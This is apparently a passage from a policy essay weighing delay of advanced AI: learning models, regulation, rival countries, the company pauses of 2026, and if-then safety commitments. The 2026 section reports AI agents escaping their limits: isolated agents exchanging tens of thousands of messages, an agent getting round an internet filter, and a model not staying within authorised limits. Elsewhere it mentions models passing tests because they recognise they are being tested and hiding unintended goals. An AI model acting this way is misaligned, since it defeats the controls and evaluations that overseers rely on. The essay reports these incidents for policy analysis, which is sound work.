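For the test to help, the developers must also act on a bad result, and stopping must prevent the catastrophe. Suppose that a rival builds without preparing whenever this country stops, as in the earlier table. Even if no preparation is necessary when AI is safe, delay with the test is then worth −17.6, slightly less than the −16 for delay without it, so the minister would do better to ignore the test. Stopping an unsafe system no longer saves anyone, and wrongly stopping a safe one gives up part of the benefit.

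### Learning as time passes

In the table, people learn only once. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns a little every year. Each sector of its economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched won't be able to switch back.

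In their numerical example, people start with a 20% credence that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster is therefore evidence that none is coming, and by Bayes' rule the credence falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40.

A planner should let a sector switch once the immediate gain is larger than

μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck),

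where μ is the current credence in a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. At the start of the example, the first three terms multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. This small chance is enough to delay most sectors, because the damage would continue indefinitely and could be up to five times as large as the sector's output. The sectors with the least potential for damage switch first, and the rest follow faster and faster as people grow more confident.

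If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60. Adoption is slower because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

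In the model, private firms switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology in each sector according to the harm it could do to others. If setting those taxes requires too much information, a government could keep the technology out of the sectors where it is most dangerous until the risk has fallen.

Acemoglu and Lensman chose the numbers behind the 40 and 60 years for illustration, and they say the real ones are hugely uncertain. It matters more that their model assumes people learn equally fast whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. That may be roughly right for misuse, which people can often spot on a small scale. But it is wrong for the loss of control over a superintelligence, because people would learn very little about whether one was safe from twenty years in which nobody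 built it.

### Learning only through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption, that society notices harm only where people use AI. If half the economy adopts a harmful system, there is a 50% chance of noticing the harm, and if nobody adopts it, there is no chance. Under this assumption, if society holds the technology back, it postpones the benefits and learns nothing about the harm.

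This example uses invented numbers and two periods that count equally. In each period, full adoption is worth 100 if AI is harmless and −400 if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 20%. The government chooses how much of the economy adopts AI in the first period. In the second, everyone adopts it unless people have noticed harm.

| Share that adopts in the first period | People can undo adoption | People can't undo adoption |
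|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 40 | 20 |
| All | 80 | 0 |

If people can undo adoption, the government should adopt AI everywhere at once. It expects to break even in the first period, and in the second it keeps AI if it proved harmless and abandons it if not. If people can't undo adoption, the government still learns for certain from full adoption whether AI is harmful, but too late to act on it. Adopting AI in half the economy is better, because it may reveal the harm while the other half can still avoid it.

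Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. His argument is strong for these harms and applies well to the wide use of existing AI systems. It doesn't apply to an existential catastrophe, because people would learn of the harm only when it happened and would have no second period in which to use the information. People can learn from smaller accidents, but only if these come first and have similar causes.

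Fisher and Hanemann had already asked how much development people need in order to learn. Oil companies can find out how much oil lies off California only by drilling, but a few exploratory wells are enough. Biologists can study much of the environmental harm from drilling without any wells. A government therefore needs to ask, for each thing it wants to know about AI, whether anyone has to build or release a more capable system to find out.

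Some questions take little work to answer. The video-game experiment, for example, showed that training can produce an unintended goal. But a system that small can't show whether a far more capable one would hide such a goal.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model where a technology can grow but never shrink, and people learn both as it grows and as time passes. Some side effects appear only after the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. The company that controls the technology knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success.

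Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit that changes with the evidence. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology itself, given only what it knows, and sets that as the maximum. The company may go more slowly. A company that holds back despite underestimating the harm must have a good reason, such as private knowledge of a danger or a wish to wait for news, so its caution also benefits everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule does better in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however little it cares about harm. Under their conditions, it is also the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that a regulator would still want to enforce later.

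This is a good argument for limiting the pace instead of choosing once between going ahead and stopping, but it still requires probabilities. The regulator calculates the limit by maximising expected value, starting from a credence that the technology is dangerous. The proof allows for the regulator's ignorance about the company, but not for ignorance about that credence. The model also assumes one company and one regulator who can forbid anything above the limit, and no such regulator governs a rival country.

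Slower growth can also give people time to make a technology safer, as preparation does in the three-option table. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology has some chance of becoming safe each year, even if that chance is lower once the technology has grown large.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report deliberately recommends no policy. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

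Waiting means something different here than in the forest example. Arrow and Fisher's government waits by keeping the forest, so it loses nothing permanently while it learns. A government that waits for evidence about AI without restricting it lets companies keep building. If one of them builds a system that people can't control, the government loses the option it was waiting to use. Option value therefore supports holding back the irreversible step, but not postponing regulation.

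Regulation can also be hard to undo. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be harmless, while harmful warming is permanent. A law on AI can create agencies and habits that outlast the reason for them. But parliaments do repeal laws, whereas extinction is irreversible, so the comparison favours caution when the law costs little and the danger is realistic.

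Some companies have already acted on inconclusive evidence. In 2025, several companies' tests couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards rather than withholding them.

### Cowen's argument that the status quo will end anyway

The option-value case for delay depends on people keeping what they have while they wait. Tyler Cowen denied that they would in the 2023 Marginal Revolution post where he also recommended radical agnosticism. For most of his readers' lives, he wrote, American power had kept them fairly safe and technology hadn't changed the world radically. He expected AI to bring radical change, and he thought the safety provided by American power was under strain too. He concluded that there was "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table" and that the question was whether people would get something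 in return for the upheaval.

He adds that America leads in AI and would gain nothing by waiting for China to develop AI that poses the same problem. He sees no prospect of international cooperation, since countries couldn't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He also expects AI to help with other existential risks.

Cowen is right that the zeros in the bottom row of the three-option table are doubtful. But if the status quo is going to end, it will end whether a country builds AI now or in two years, and waiting two years may still make AI safer. His argument works against people who want to keep the world of 2023, but it is much weaker against people who want to reach the same technology later and better prepared, unless delay gives the lead to someone more careless.

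Delay does other harm even without a rival. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 31 million in six months. Suppose that advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of them. A six-month delay would then lead to about 3 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.04 percentage points would save as many lives on average. That is a small reduction, but a delay achieves it only if people use the six months to make AI safer.

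The dangers that AI might have reduced also continue during a delay. If pandemics and wars carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and advanced AI would halve that chance, then each year of delay adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. Both drawbacks grow roughly in proportion to the length of the delay, while researchers probably make the easiest safety discoveries first. The first year of delay is therefore usually easier to justify than the tenth.

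### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 tested the claim that competition makes delay impossible. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is what we would expect from Cowen's argument.

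Companies nevertheless paused several times later in the year. After its agents' attack in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and most other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed that it was delaying the training of a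 new model.

A leading company can stop for weeks without losing its position. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents or bad test results, and none lasted long enough to show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

A few weeks were enough to find out much of what had gone wrong in July, but not to prevent a new failure. While OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But on 20 September, after training had resumed, another OpenAI agent got round an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot.

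Suppose that, in the earlier example of a national slowdown, the developers instead pause for only six weeks. This lowers their chance of being first from 80% to 78%, and their system's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The pause then reduces the total risk unless the rival's system has more than a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe. For the longer slowdown, that limit was about 18%. It is therefore easier to be confident that a short pause helps, but it helps less. If the rival's system carries a 30% risk, the pause lowers the total only from 14% to 13.6%.

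Companies and governments have also proposed slowing down together. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps in September: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Evaluators can help people learn faster, but of the three steps only the other two would give people more time, and no company can take those alone.

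On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Those measures could make a company's safety claims easier to check without making any company slow down.

A binding international halt, such as the treaty MIRI has drafted, would be a different kind of delay because it could last for years and stop rivals as well. The pauses of 2026 are poor evidence about whether countries could agree on one. Cowen's claim that international cooperation is not an option now looks too strong, since CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* that the two governments had at least agreed to talk about AI safety. But that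 is still far from agreeing to inspections of each other's data centres.

During a halt, researchers could spend years studying existing systems, with no pressure to finish before the next one appeared. But they couldn't study behaviour that emerges only in more capable systems, because the treaty would forbid building them. Supporters of a halt have to argue that studying existing systems would be enough to make the next step safe, or that countries could later allow a few carefully controlled experiments.

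### Commitments tied to evidence

People who disagree about whether to slow down now may agree on what should make them slow down later. A company or government can make an "if-then" commitment, which states in advance what evidence will trigger what action. For example, a company might promise to stop developing a model if tests show that it can give novices real help with a biological weapon, and to resume only when adequate safeguards are in place. Someone who thinks the evidence will never appear can accept the commitment because they expect to give up little, while someone who expects the evidence soon gets a pause once it appears.

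Most leading AI companies have published commitments of this kind. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 with frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, and the planned responses for crossing them range from restricting access to pausing development. Many of the measures are voluntary. The update cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently, doing best on labelling AI-made content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

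The promises to stop were often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they would put development on hold until they had sufficient controls. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. The wording explains some of the low scores:

- OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at critical levels of capability, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
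- Anthropic, before its change in February 2026, promised to pause the training of more capable models and used weaker language about releasing them.
- Meta promised to stop if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Under that wording, a model might stop counting as dangerous once a competitor had released one that was equally dangerous.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily" shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

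A commitment can fail because nobody notices that its condition has been met. A model may pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested, or the threshold may be too vague to tell whether the model has crossed it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model in its fourth safety level, although the company expected to reach that level within two years.

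The same paper recommends a large gap between the level of capability that developers must report and the level that triggers a pause. The gap has to allow for progress between tests. If a model's score on a dangerous task rises 10 points a month and developers test it every three months, the score can rise 30 points between tests. Developers who must pause at 80 should therefore start reporting, and testing more often, at 50 or below.

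A company can also abandon a commitment by rewriting it when keeping it would hurt its business. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted until competition made it inconvenient, which is when such a pledge is supposed to matter. Koh and Sanguanmoo's idea of a rule that people will still want to enforce later helps explain this failure. A company that would lose its lead by pausing has a strong reason to change its mind, however sincere it was at the start, and everyone else can predict this.

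In the three-option table, delay with the safety test was worth 41.6, assuming the developers always obey the result. If there is an even chance that they will ignore it and build anyway, delay is worth (41.6 − 16)/2 = 12.8. If the chance that they obey is less than about 28%, the value of delay falls below 0.

A less obvious difficulty is that the company that promises to pause may also decide when to resume, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. The threshold did have an effect, since OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra in August and restricted the model's most dangerous abilities. A pause that ends when the safeguards are ready may be what a good commitment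 looks like. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the project and decided when the safeguards were good enough. A government that wants to rely on such a commitment needs someone other than the company to judge at least the safeguards.
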